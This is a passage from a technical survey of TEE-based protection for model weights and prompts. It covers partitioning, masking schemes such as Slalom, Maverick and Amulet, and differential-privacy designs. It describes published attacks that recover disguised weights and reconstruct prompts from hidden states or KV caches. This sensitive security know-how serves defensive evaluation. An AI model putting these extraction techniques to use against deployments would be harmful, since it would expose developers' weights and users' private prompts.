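With TEESlice, copies averaged 1.23 times the black-box baseline, and membership guesses were no better than chance. The worst case for copying was VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where the copy reached 30.9% against a baseline of 14.6%. About two-thirds of that difference arose because the public backbone, a ResNet-18, was a better starting point than the public VGG-16 used for the baseline. An attacker who started from the backbone and knew nothing about the slices reached 25.7%. Someone attacking a fully shielded model could also download the backbone, so this part of the difference isn't a leak.

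On average, TEESlice had to run 5% of the arithmetic in the TEE. On a desktop computer with SGX and an older Nvidia GPU, it was about 18 times faster than running the whole model in SGX. It was still much slower than the GPU alone, processing 47 to 65 images per second with ResNet-18 instead of 289. The GPU accounted for less than 3% of the running time. Moving data took 36%, and the TEE's calculations took most of the rest.

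The researchers report no loss of accuracy, which is true on average but not in every case. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.9% to 76.8%, more than the 1% drop the training program was meant to allow.

*TBNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also retrains the model before splitting it. The exposed half sends intermediate results into the TEE and gets nothing back, so the operator never sees the output of a shielded layer. On a Raspberry Pi, the split model ran at most 1.22 times faster than the whole original model in the TEE.

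To use TEESlice, the developer needs a public model good enough to build on and has to decide on the split before training. Converting a finished private model requires training it again.

### Language models built on a public model

Some language models meet these conditions. Suppose the hospital's supplier has adapted an open model to medical records with *LoRA*, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside each chosen layer. In one of Li and colleagues' test models, a layer had 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, and the matrices beside it had 2 × 768 × 4 = 6,144, about 1% as many. The supplier could keep these matrices in the TEE and expose the original weights, which are already public.

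Li and colleagues present this as protection for large language models, but they tested it on vision transformers, which are image classifiers with the same basic architecture as language models. The private matrices needed only 0.089% of the arithmetic on average, not counting the non-linear operations that the TEE also has to run, and accuracy barely changed. The researchers did not test attacks on these models either.

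The TEESlice paper's only security test on text used BART, a small language model from before the chatbot era, on three sentence-classification tasks. Attackers' copies of the model averaged 55.5% accuracy when TEESlice protected it, 56.1% when the whole model was shielded, and 81.5% when it had no protection. This is encouraging, but the model returned only labels. A chatbot returns whole paragraphs, which give even a black-box attacker much more to learn from.

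Attention in transformers is also hard to run securely on an exposed GPU. It multiplies values that all depend on the prompt, and the masks in TEESlice work efficiently only when one side of the multiplication is known beforehand. Li and colleagues propose using training to replace some of the model's attention modules with a simpler kind.

### Models trained from scratch

A developer who trains a large model from scratch has no public backbone. In the equation above, the whole private weight comes from the developer's own training, so TEESlice would have to keep every weight in the TEE. The developer could use a competitor's open model as the backbone, but small slices would have to supply everything that makes the developer's own model better than the competitor's.

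Without a public model of the same type, the operator also can't start the attack by replacing the hidden weights with nearly correct ones, so Zhang and colleagues' numbers don't carry over directly. But the exposed weights are worth more. If the enclave held the largest 1% of Kimi K3's weights, the operator would still have 99% of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model and would only need to reconstruct the rest.

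How hard it is to replace the hidden layers seems to depend on which ones are hidden. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Archilles' Heel in Semi-open LLMs*, studied language models with a few hidden layers and the rest open to customers, who could adapt the model on their own machines. Hiding only the output layer, which earlier research had tried on small models, did not work. According to *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, a later version of the paper, an attacker could train a replacement for that layer and get a functionally equivalent model.

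Hiding the same number of layers near the input gave stronger protection. Huang and colleagues prove that a deep transformer has a *transition layer*, and that even small errors in reconstructing the layers before it can ruin the copy. This result is the best argument for partitioning a finished language model, since the method needs neither retraining nor a public backbone. It also conflicts with the idea that partitioning a model after training cannot work.

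The result is weaker against an operator who watches the data crossing the TEE's boundary. If the bottom layers run in a TEE and the rest run on an ordinary GPU, the operator can read the hidden states leaving the TEE unless the design masks them. In Kimi K3, that gives the operator 7,168 numbers per token, far more information for training a replacement than the model's answers provide. The operator can also choose the prompts.

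*SLIP* (2024) takes an already trained language model and splits the weight matrices of certain critical layers between a trusted and an untrusted machine, using singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simpler ones. The untrusted machine gets all the other layers. The paper argues that an attacker on that machine learns nothing beyond what the model's answers reveal, but this depends on the hypothesis that every large language model has a safe split. If Zhang and colleagues are right about how training spreads information, that hypothesis needs strong evidence for each model.

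Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *SecureInfer*, side with Zhang and colleagues. They argue that rules designed for image models fail on language models, which spread meaning over many layers, attention heads and token positions. Their design puts the parts they consider most sensitive in SGX. On LLaMA-2 cut down to four layers, it produced 8.4 tokens per second, compared with 17.4 on the GPU alone and 1.8 in SGX alone.

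These results provide little evidence about security. The simulated attacker only sent queries and never used the exposed parts, and the system also altered its outputs, so the test cannot show what the partition contributed. The paper also describes the design inconsistently. Its abstract puts the non-linear layers in the enclave, but its table of components puts the activation functions on the GPU.

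In SecureInfer, each transfer from the GPU to the processor took 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds, a delay that becomes a problem for larger models. With one transfer for each of Kimi K3's 93 layers, the transfers would take 19 to 28 milliseconds per token, limiting a single conversation to about 36 to 54 tokens per second even if computation took no time. Splitting the model between the enclave and the GPU at only one point avoids most of that delay.

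### Shielding the whole model on a phone

All these designs assume that a TEE can't use a fast accelerator. That is no longer true of servers with confidential GPUs, but it is still true of ordinary graphics cards. Li and colleagues note that in June 2024 an H100 cost about $30,000, while an RTX 4090, which has no TEE, cost less than $2,000.

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption for phones. It uses Arm TrustZone, which divides a device into a normal world, with the usual operating system and apps, and a secure world, with a small trusted system. The secure world normally runs small programs such as fingerprint checks, but TZ-LLM puts the entire language model there and lets it use the phone's NPU.

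Llama-3-8B takes up 8 GB at one byte per weight, which is too much memory for a phone to set aside permanently. Loading the model only when needed delays the first token by up to 11.6 seconds, because the phone has to free a continuous block of memory, read the file and decrypt it. A model uses its weights in a fixed order, so TZ-LLM does this work for later layers while the NPU computes earlier ones. When memory is free, it also keeps some of the first layers loaded between requests.

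The other obstacle was sharing the NPU with ordinary apps. Without an NPU, the test board took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. But copying the NPU's whole driver into the secure world would add about 60,000 lines of code that the developer has to trust. Wang and colleagues instead wrote a secure driver of about 1,000 lines, which only starts the model's jobs and protects them while they run. The normal driver still handles everything else, such as scheduling and power management.

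TZ-LLM was tested with several models, the largest of them Llama-3-8B, on a board with a Rockchip processor. Compared with an unprotected system that used the same loading method, it took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce the first token, depending on the model and task. After that, it generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model, find a public backbone or guess which layers are sensitive.

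TZ-LLM protects the weights from the phone's owner only if the owner attacks through software. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so someone who attached a probe to the memory wires could read the weights in plaintext. Wang and colleagues leave defense against that attack to future hardware.

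## Masking the computation that runs outside the enclave

Splitting a model between an enclave and an ordinary accelerator leaves the accelerator with real weights, real intermediate values, or both. *Masking* disguises these numbers before they leave the enclave, so that the accelerator can still multiply them and the enclave can correct the result. Researchers can mask a model's inputs with provable security, though this adds overhead. Masking the weights is much harder, and attackers have broken several published schemes.

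### Hiding the input

Most designs build on a method that Tramèr and Boneh published in *Slalom* (2018). Write W for a layer's weights, x for its input and r for a list of random numbers. Multiplication by W is linear, so

W(x + r) − Wr = Wx

The enclave adds r, the accelerator multiplies, and the enclave subtracts Wr, which it has computed beforehand. All arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means that only the remainder after division by that prime counts. Suppose that the prime is 101 and W has the rows (2, 3) and (1, 4):

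1. Before any input arrives, the enclave picks r = (11, 20) and computes Wr = (2×11 + 3×20, 1×11 + 4×20) = (82, 91).
2. The input x = (5, 7) arrives, and the enclave sends the accelerator x + r = (16, 27).
3. The accelerator computes W(16, 27) = (113, 124), which is (12, 23) modulo 101, and returns it.
4. The enclave subtracts (82, 91) and gets (−70, −68), which is (31, 33) modulo 101.

Multiplying directly gives the same answer: (2×5 + 3×7, 1×5 + 4×7) = (31, 33).

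The operator sees only (16, 27). That could be the input (5, 7) with the mask (11, 20), or the input (0, 0) with the mask (16, 27). For each of the 10,201 possible inputs, exactly one mask produces (16, 27), and all masks are equally likely, so the operator learns nothing about x. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a whole network, assuming the enclave has a secure random number generator. The method works only on whole numbers, so they rounded weights and inputs, which lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

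Slalom does not protect the weights. The accelerator needs W to do the multiplication, so the operator can read its entries, 2, 3, 1 and 4. Slalom is meant for public models and for cloud companies that run their own models. It could hide the lawyer's contract, but not the weights that a supplier installs at the hospital.

An operator could also return a wrong answer, so Slalom checks results with a test called Freivalds' algorithm. The enclave picks secret random numbers s, such as (3, 5), and computes sW = (11, 29) in advance. If the result y is correct, s·y must equal (sW)·x. Here both are 258, or 56 modulo 101. If the operator had returned 13 instead of 12, the enclave would have y = (32, 33), and s·y would be 59 modulo 101. The test needs about one multiplication per input and output, far fewer than the layer itself. With larger random numbers and two tests per layer, a wrong result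 from a 50-layer network has less than one chance in 22 billion of passing.

### What fresh masks cost

Like the pads in counter-mode encryption, each mask is safe for only one use. Every input therefore needs a new r and a new Wr, and computing Wr takes as much work as computing Wx. With Slalom, the enclave still has to do these multiplications, but it can do them in advance when it is less busy, which suits a service with bursts of requests better than one that is busy all day.

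The corrections also take up space. The enclave can regenerate r from a short seed, but it has to store Wr, encrypted, in ordinary memory or on disk. The image classifier VGG-16 needs one correction for each of the 13.6 million numbers its layers output per image, which comes to 54 MB at four bytes each. A language model would need much more. If each of Kimi K3's 93 layers did only one masked multiplication with 7,168 outputs, the corrections would take 2.7 MB per token, and 27 GB for the lawyer's contract.

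On a desktop processor with SGX and an Nvidia GPU, Slalom classified 4 to 11 times as many images per second as the enclave alone, not counting preparation time. The unprotected GPU was more than 50 times as fast as the enclave, so Slalom reached about a fifth of the GPU's speed at best.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) prepares masks with much less computation. It computes each mask as r = Ge, where G is a fixed public matrix and e is a secret list of mostly zeros. The product WG is the same for every request, so it has to be computed only once per model. The enclave then gets Wr by adding up the few columns of WG that e selects. These masks are not perfectly random, so privacy depends on a standard cryptographic assumption, a form of *learning parity with noise* (LPN), under which nobody can efficiently tell them from random ones. *Maverick* also shows that an earlier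 method for reducing the computation needed to make masks could leak information about the input.

Maverick was tested on the open model Qwen2.5-72B, with H200 GPUs connected by NVLink. A trusted GPU handled the masks and the non-linear operations, and one untrusted GPU did the large multiplications. The trusted side's work took 19 to 27 milliseconds per generated token, not counting the time to prepare the masks.

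Maverick keeps attention, which is hard to mask efficiently, on the trusted side. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) does the same and keeps the KV cache inside a confidential virtual machine. The trusted share of the work therefore grows with the prompt's length. That paper also covers the case where the cloud company won't show its weights to the customer's virtual machine. The correction then depends on a mask only the customer knows and weights only the cloud company knows, so the two sides compute it with a protocol that reveals neither.

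*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) avoids stored corrections by mixing the hidden states of a batch with a fresh secret matrix. The TEE later reverses the mixing. The security argument is weaker because some kinds of mixing preserve relationships between the hidden states. In a prototype with a remote accelerator, moving the data took more time than mixing it.

### Disguising the weights

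The obvious way to hide weights is to turn Slalom around and add a random matrix R to them:

(W + R)x − Rx = Wx

When the weights W are masked by adding R, the enclave has to subtract Rx from the accelerator's result, and it can't compute Rx in advance because x arrives with the request. If R is fully random, computing Rx takes as much work as computing Wx, so the enclave gains nothing by using the accelerator. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* calls this option "self-defeating". Designers have therefore looked for masks simple enough to remove with little computation, but that simplicity has repeatedly helped attackers.

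Shuffling and scaling take the least computation of the masking methods. In the example, the enclave could swap the two rows of W, multiply (1, 4) by 5 and (2, 3) by 2, and give the accelerator the rows (5, 20) and (4, 6). For x = (5, 7), the accelerator returns (165, 62). The enclave divides by 5 and 2 to get (33, 31), then swaps the numbers back to get (31, 33).

*ShadowNet* (2020) applied similar transformations to the weights of the layers it ran on a phone's GPU. Its TEE also masked the inputs to those layers and restored their outputs. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, ShadowNet did no better on average than no protection.

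The example shows one reason such disguises fail. The row (5, 20) is five times as long as (1, 4) but points in the same direction. If the developer started from a public model, the private rows still point in nearly the same directions as the public ones, so an attacker can match them. According to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, researchers showed in 2025 that five widely used schemes had this weakness.

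The same researchers proposed **ArrowCloak** as a remedy. It changes each row's direction before shuffling:

exposed row = p × private row + q × v

Each row has its own p and q, and the whole layer shares the secret row v. To restore the output, the TEE multiplies v by the input once, subtracts the right multiple of the result from each output and divides by that row's p. The TEE also runs the non-linear layers. *Amulet* puts ArrowCloak's inference time at roughly 1.5 times that of TSQP, an earlier scheme that only scales the weights.

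ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights amounts to solving *learning with errors* (LWE), the problem of finding secret numbers from equations that each contain a small random error. Much modern cryptography relies on LWE being hard. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* finds that the argument is backwards. A proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve LWE, but the designers only rewrote their own problem to look like LWE. That doesn't show their problem is hard, because an easy problem can look like a special case of a hard one. LWE also requires independent, uniformly random numbers, which a model's weights are not.

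An attacker can exploit the weakness in practice. Every row in a layer contains a multiple of the same v, so the rows together reveal v. Across six combinations of model and task, the researchers recovered at least 99.92% of the hidden order using only the disguised weights and the public starting model. Their rebuilt classifiers, based on ViT-B/16, BERT-base and GPT-2, gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

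A designer could respond by using many shared rows instead of one. In a test on BERT-base with two possible answers, the rebuilt model agreed with the original 95.5% of the time when there were 64 shared rows. With 512, agreement fell to 48%, no better than guessing, although the attack still recovered 99.98% of the hidden order. But undoing 512 shared rows takes the TEE 2 × 768 × 512 = 786,432 multiplications per token, more than the 768 × 768 = 589,824 it would need to run a square layer of BERT-base itself.

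*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* reduces the disguises in seven schemes, published from 2021 to 2025, to four operations: shuffling, scaling, changing a small fraction of the weights, and adding a mask built from a few shared directions. Any combination of these operations fits one formula, and the paper's attack works against that formula. As a remedy, the paper proposes also mixing rows and columns with one another. In tests on models up to Qwen2.5-1.5B, this reduced the accuracy of stolen copies to the black-box baseline on average. The researchers tested the remedy only against their existing attack, not one adapted to the new disguise, and do not claim that it is secure in general.

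Both of these attacks rely on a public model that the developer adapted, but reusing masks also exposes models trained from scratch. TransLinkGuard, a scheme for language models on customers' devices, shuffles the weights and uses Slalom-style masks to hide the shuffle. Preparing a fresh correction for each mask would be too slow for the TEE. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* examines the shortcut of storing a few masks with their corrections and combining them in random proportions. Because every combination comes from the same small set, an observer can eventually separate the masks from the data. The researchers recovered one layer's secrets from LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes, without a public model, and report that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters. The same shortcut also let them bypass the tampering checks of SOTER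 and TSQP.

### Carrying the disguise through the model

The schemes so far remove the disguise after each linear layer. *Amulet* leaves it on until the end. If A and B are secret matrices, the accelerator receives the input as Ax and the weights as BWA⁻¹. Multiplying them gives

(BWA⁻¹)(Ax) = BWx

A cancels out, and the next layer's weights include B⁻¹ to cancel B. The TEE disguises the weights in advance, so during a request it only masks the input and restores the output.

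Non-linear layers complicate this because they give wrong results on mixed numbers. For example, one common function replaces negative values with zero. It turns 5 and −3 into 5 and 0, which add up to 5. If mixing has already added them, its input is 2, which it leaves unchanged. The function does work on shuffled numbers, so Amulet turns the mixture into a shuffle hidden in a larger matrix, applies the function and mixes the numbers again. The GPU does all of this without access to the original values.

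With these extra steps, inference on models from ResNet-18 to GPT-2 took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as without protection, which was still 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the TEE. Amulet comes with a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. None of the attacks described above targeted Amulet, but its proof needs independent review because ArrowCloak's mathematical argument also looked convincing until other researchers checked it.

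In *SLIM* (ICML 2026), Wang, Guan and colleagues carry disguised values through several consecutive layers before returning to the TEE. They mix small groups of weights with reflection matrices, which take little computation to apply, and shuffle the result repeatedly. They report speeds up to 13.8 times those of earlier schemes and say their evaluations show robust security.

SecureInfer, the partition by Nayan and colleagues described earlier, also uses one-time masks for values that pass between the enclave and the GPU. On its small test model, the first token took 123 milliseconds, compared with 57 milliseconds on the GPU alone. Nayan and colleagues give no security proof.

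MOSAIC, a 2026 system that Merbaum and colleagues compare with Maverick, hides both the inputs and the weights. It relies on LWE and LPN. It adds a little noise to the results and doesn't check them for tampering. On Qwen2.5-72B, it used three untrusted GPUs, and its trusted side took 43 milliseconds per token.

| Scheme | What it hides | Largest model in the tests | Speed | Security argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
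| Slalom | Inputs | VGG-16, 138 million parameters | 4 to 11 times as fast as the enclave alone | Proof |
| Maverick | Inputs | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 to 27 ms of trusted work per token | Proof that assumes LPN |
| MOSAIC | Inputs and weights | Qwen2.5-72B | 43 ms of trusted work per token | Relies on LWE and LPN |
| ArrowCloak | Weights | GPT-2, in the later attack | About 1.5 times TSQP's inference time | LWE argument, since refuted |
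| Amulet | Weights | GPT-2 | 2.8 to 4.8 times the unprotected time | Proof by its designers |
| SecureInfer | Parts of the model | LLaMA-2 cut to four layers | 2.06 times the unprotected time | Resistance to a simulated attacker |

Some designs combine provably secure components with unproven ones. According to *SpliTEE* (2026), which itself adds noise to hide prompts, one component of the TwinShield scheme is secure if its cipher is secure, but another is ad hoc and vulnerable to algebraic attacks.

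A developer who can rent confidential GPUs has little reason to accept these overheads, since *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, puts the slowdown on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs below 7% for most language-model queries.

### Crossings per token

Slalom, ShadowNet, TSQP and ArrowCloak all return to the TEE at every layer, which in a language model usually means four round trips per layer. One trip covers the queries, keys and values of attention, which the accelerator can compute together. Attention's output and the two halves of the feed-forward network each need their own trip. With 93 layers, Kimi K3 would need 372 round trips for each token. At the transfer times that Nayan and colleagues measured, these trips would limit a single conversation to about 9 to 13 tokens per second.

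Maverick's privacy mode also needs a round trip for each multiplication, except for some that it combines, so Merbaum and colleagues recommend it only for machines with a very fast connection. Amulet needs two crossings per inference, regardless of the number of layers. A language model runs once for each new token, so generating text with Amulet takes two crossings per token.

The difference matters more when a model is spread over many accelerators. Kimi K3's weights would fill at least 18 H100s. With Slalom's method, these GPUs could add their masked partial results without exposing the underlying values, because addition preserves the masks. But they would then have to send the sum to the TEE and wait for the next masked input, so all the hidden states of every conversation would pass through the TEE. For the lawyer's contract, even one exchange per layer would move 27 GB in each direction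 at four bytes per number. That would take about half a second each way at the 55 GB per second that Yin and Wang measured on an unprotected link.

With Amulet's method, accelerators could in principle pass disguised hidden states directly to each other. But its designers built it for single devices such as phones and laptops, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Nobody appears to have tested any of these masking schemes on a model near frontier size. The largest model in any of the masking tests, Qwen2.5-72B, has about a fortieth of Kimi K3's parameters. Maverick has run a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4, but only in a mode that checks the results and leaves the prompt visible.

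## Protecting prompts when only part of inference is shielded

Slalom's masks hide a prompt from an untrusted GPU, but they add a lot of overhead, so many designs leave some of the model's intermediate values readable or only lightly disguised. In published tests, researchers often recovered almost all of a prompt from such values.

### What memory reveals besides the text

**Token embeddings** are the first values a model computes from a prompt. Each embedding is a fixed list of numbers (3,072 in Llama-3.2-3B) that the model looks up for a token. Anyone who has the model's embedding table can match each embedding to its token and read the prompt.

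*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) recovered prompts almost perfectly from **hidden states**, even though these combine each token with the tokens before it and no longer resemble embeddings after many layers. The attack assumes that the operator has the model's weights, as with any open model. An earlier version, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, reports tests on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, using hidden states from six layers between the 1st and the 26th. With Gemma-2-2B, the attack recovered every prompt exactly from all six layers. With Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered all prompts from the first four layers tested, 99.9% from layer 21 and 99.7% from layer 26. Recovering a prompt typically took about two minutes, and smaller tests with more than 200 tokens gave similar results.

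Shuffling the hidden states barely protected prompts. Three published schemes, PermLLM, STIP and Centaur, let the operator see shuffled hidden states, on the grounds that there are too many possible orders to search. Thomas and colleagues shuffled both the order of the tokens and the numbers within each hidden state, and still recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of prompts exactly.

Other researchers have obtained lower but still high rates:

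- *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports exact recovery of 73% of 100 ten-token prompts from the last layer, and recommends treating these states as being as sensitive as the text.
- Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, studied models whose layers run on several parties' machines. Two of their attacks were over 90% accurate, and a third, under tighter constraints, was typically over 50% accurate.

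A prompt recovered with errors can still reveal private information. In one example from Luo and colleagues, the recovered text had wrong capitals and verb endings but still named the "British film maker Dominic".

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) claims that different prompts always produce different internal states. If so, deeper layers do not destroy the information in a prompt, although recovering it could still take a lot of computation.

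The **KV cache** is just as revealing. Each entry corresponds to one token of the prompt. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the KV-Cloak study showed a provider who holds the cache can recover the prompt from a single layer of it.

**Output probabilities** come directly from the last hidden state. Llama-3.2-3B multiplies that state's 3,072 numbers by a table to score each of 128,256 possible next tokens. Someone with the table and all the scores can calculate the (normalised) hidden state. There is less evidence about how much of a prompt the hidden state reveals. In the closest test, *SpliTEE* trained a model to reconstruct prompts from the values entering this last step. The model recovered 76% of the original tokens, but more than half of the tokens it produced were wrong.

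Adding random noise to the hidden states can make prompts harder to recover. According to *SpliTEE*, *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) found that noise strong enough to do this also made the model's answers much worse. Designers therefore need to remove the noise before it affects the answer, or add it where it does less harm.

### What a privacy budget promises

*Differential privacy* is a way to measure how much random noise hides. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for databases. A randomised program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two inputs x and x′ that differ in one item and any output y,

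Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y]

The number ε is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. Suppose one word of the lawyer's contract is either "Rotterdam" or "Hamburg", and the operator considers both equally likely. After seeing the output, the operator can become at most 73% sure of the right word with a budget of 1, and at most 95% sure with a budget of 3.

That promise covers a single difference. If two contracts differ in ten words and the program treats each word separately, a budget of 1 per word adds up to 10 for the whole difference. The operator could then be more than 99.99% sure which contract it has. A budget also doesn't cover what the operator can infer from the surrounding text. If the rest of the contract mentions Dutch law and the river Maas, the operator can guess "Rotterdam" without seeing the word.

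### Replacing words before they leave the user's machine

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection*, add the noise to the text itself. Their design puts the model's embedding layer in an SGX enclave on the user's own machine, and the remaining layers run on ordinary GPUs. The enclave hides the developer's embedding layer from the user, and the altered words are meant to hide the prompt from the operator. "Rotterdam" would take the following path:

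1. The enclave checks how common the word is. It treats the rarest 20% of tokens as sensitive.
2. If "Rotterdam" is sensitive, the enclave takes the 30 words closest to it in meaning, adds random noise to their similarity scores and picks the word with the highest score, perhaps "Antwerp". It replaces more common words in the same way, but only 30% of the time.
3. The enclave looks up the embedding of "Antwerp" and sends it to the operator's GPUs, which run the other layers normally.

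Yu and colleagues state a privacy budget of ε for telling two sensitive words apart, and about ε + 1.2 for telling a sensitive word from a common one. However, their proof assumes that both words share one list of possible replacements, when each word has its own. If "Antwerp" is on the list for "Rotterdam" but not for "insulin", an operator that sees "Antwerp" can rule out "insulin" completely, which no finite ε allows. The design is therefore better at hiding which port the contract names than at hiding that it names a port. The operator also sees most common words unchanged, and its GPUs compute the reply.

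The replacements reduce accuracy. The small language model BERT classified 90.5% of film reviews correctly with the original text, 82.7% with a budget of 1, and 84.5% with a budget of 3. On a question-answering test, its accuracy fell from 90.6% to between 80.8% and 82.4%. Replacing "awful" with "dreadful" doesn't change how a review is classified, but a lawyer who asks which port a contract names would get the wrong answer if the port's name had been replaced.

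Inference took 29% longer with Llama2-7B and 38% longer with Llama3-8B than when the model was split the same way but unprotected. Most of the extra time came from SGX, and choosing the new words accounted for less than 1%.

### SpliTEE: noise that the TEE removes again

*SpliTEE*, published in September 2026, protects the prompt without changing its words. It works like Slalom, but the disguise is random noise scaled to a privacy budget, so the model does not have to round its numbers. "Rotterdam" is processed as follows:

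1. A confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor looks up the word's embedding.
2. In each layer, the virtual machine adds fresh noise to the current values and sends them to the GPU, which multiplies them by the weights.
3. The virtual machine subtracts the effect of the noise, which it calculated in advance. It then computes attention itself, so the KV cache never leaves the TEE.
4. It sends two more noisy values to the GPU in the same layer, one for attention's output and one for the first half of the feed-forward network. It runs the second half itself, because the noise needed there would cause large rounding errors.
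5. After the last layer, the GPU calculates the scores for the next token from noisy values, and the virtual machine removes the noise and picks the token. The operator therefore doesn't see the reply either.

*SpliTEE* uses a variant of differential privacy based on the bell curve, so its budgets have a slightly different meaning. With a budget of 1, someone guessing which of two equally likely inputs was used is right at most 69% of the time. When the noise covers several values, the total budget is the square root of the sum of the squared budgets. For a 100-token prompt sent to the GPU once, a budget of 1 per token gives a total of √100 = 10, at which the guess can already be nearly certain.

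The real total is higher still, because the virtual machine sends values to the GPU in every layer for every new token. With three noisy values in each of its 28 layers, Llama-3.2-3B produces 84 per token. A 100-token prompt with a 200-token reply produces about 25,000, which brings the total budget to about 160. At that level, the formula rules out almost nothing. The researchers acknowledge that a full account would include all these values, but leave them out because the noise would become overwhelming.

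The evidence that *SpliTEE* hides prompts therefore comes from tests. The researchers trained a model to reconstruct prompts from what the GPU sees in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B, and tried it on 500 prompts of 100 to 300 tokens:

| Noise | Original tokens recovered | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 80% |
| Budget of 1 per token | 22% | 5% |

Two unrelated prompts shared 22% of their tokens on average, so the second result is no better than chance. GPT-5.4 could raise the similarity to 90% by cleaning up the recovered text, but only when no noise was added. A stronger attack that combined several values from the same layer failed with a budget of 1,000 but reached 78% similarity with a budget of 2,500.

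These results suggest a wide safety margin, but only against this kind of attack. Even without noise, the attack recovered less than three-quarters of the tokens, while Thomas and colleagues recovered nearly every prompt in full from other models. The attack also used only one layer at a time, although the operator can record all of them.

Removing the noise leaves small rounding errors, which can change the answer when two candidate tokens have almost the same score. Of 100 answers, 84 matched the original model's exactly with a budget of 1, and all 100 did with a budget of 10. With about 13 times as much noise, so that the total budget for sending the prompt to the GPU once was 1, only 10 answers matched exactly, though the answers stayed close in meaning to the originals. An adapted version of Slalom produced no exact matches.

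On average, *SpliTEE* took 8.4 times as long as the GPU alone, while running everything on the processor inside the TEE took 14 times as long. With Qwen3-4B, a reply of 800 tokens took up to 36 seconds instead of almost 83. The method is useful mainly to someone whose GPU has no TEE.

### Keeping the user's share of the cache in a TEE

*Confidential Prompting* (Gim, Li and Zhong, 2024) treats the model's provider and the cloud company as one party that the user does not trust. Each user could hide prompts from both by running a private copy of the model in a confidential virtual machine, but a 13-billion-parameter model takes 27 GB, so only three copies fit on an 80 GB GPU. The paper's design instead gives each user a small virtual machine that holds only the prompt and its KV cache, and all users share one copy of the model outside these machines.

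1. The virtual machine receives the encrypted contract, fetches the weights one layer at a time and processes the prompt. It stores a key and a value for "Rotterdam" in every layer and discards the weights.
2. To produce a new token, the provider's GPU computes a *query* in each layer, a list of numbers that attention compares with the stored keys. It sends the query to the virtual machine.
3. The virtual machine compares the query with the keys of the contract, including the one for "Rotterdam", and returns a weighted average of the contract's values.
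4. The GPU does the same for the tokens of the reply so far and merges the two averages.
5. After the last layer, the virtual machine picks the new token and sends it to the user and the provider.

The merging is exact, so the model's answers do not change. If the contract's tokens have a total weight of 3 and an average of 10, and the reply's tokens have a total weight of 1 and an average of 2, the merged result is (3 × 10 + 1 × 2) / 4 = 8. This equals the weighted average of all the tokens taken together.

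The guarantee depends on Gim and colleagues' assumptions that the provider follows the protocol and has limited computing power. They argue that nobody can directly reverse the averages, but they do not prove that the averages hide the prompt, and they concede that a provider with unlimited computing power could reconstruct it. Thomas and colleagues used the prompt's own hidden states, so their recovery rates don't apply directly here, where the provider sees only the reply's hidden states. But each of the reply's hidden states also depends on the prompt, and a long reply gives the provider thousands of them.

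The provider also reads the reply. If the lawyer asks for a summary, the reply contains the main points of the contract. Gim and colleagues therefore add decoys. The virtual machine finds sensitive details such as names and dates, creates copies of the prompt with plausible substitutes, and has the provider answer all of them. Only the user knows which answer is real. With λ decoys, the provider's chance of picking the real prompt is at most

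1/(λ + 1) + ε

where ε here limits how much more or less plausible the decoys may be than the original. With ε at 0.1, the system found about 52 decoys for a person's age, so the provider could guess right at most 12% of the time. This assumes that the language model that creates the decoys judges plausibility correctly. It works poorly for details with few or no plausible alternatives, and it doesn't hide anything the system fails to mark as sensitive.

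On an H100 with several users, the design was up to five times faster than giving each user a private copy of the model. The first token took about 15 times as long as with one shared model in a confidential virtual machine, because each user's virtual machine has to process its prompt separately. Exchanging queries and averages took up to 40% of the total time. Eight decoys added less than 3% for a single user, and 128 added about 30%.

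*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* criticises this design for exposing the reply. Its own system, Talaria, keeps the reply inside the virtual machine too. In its tests, masking the values sent to the GPU cut token recovery from over 97.5% to 1.34% without changing the answers. However, its security argument depends on the mask covering every direction in which a hidden state can vary. As described, the masks cannot do this, because they combine rows the GPU already has, and there are fewer of these rows than directions.

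| Design | What the operator sees | Answer quality | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | The altered prompt and the reply | Accuracy falls by 6 to 10 percentage points | 29% to 38% more than the same division without protection |
| *SpliTEE* | Noisy values from every layer | 84% of answers identical with a budget of 1 | 8.4 times the GPU alone |
| Gim and colleagues | The reply, mixed with decoys, and averages computed from the prompt | Identical | About 15 times as long to the first token as with a shared model |

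### A small secret in a large region

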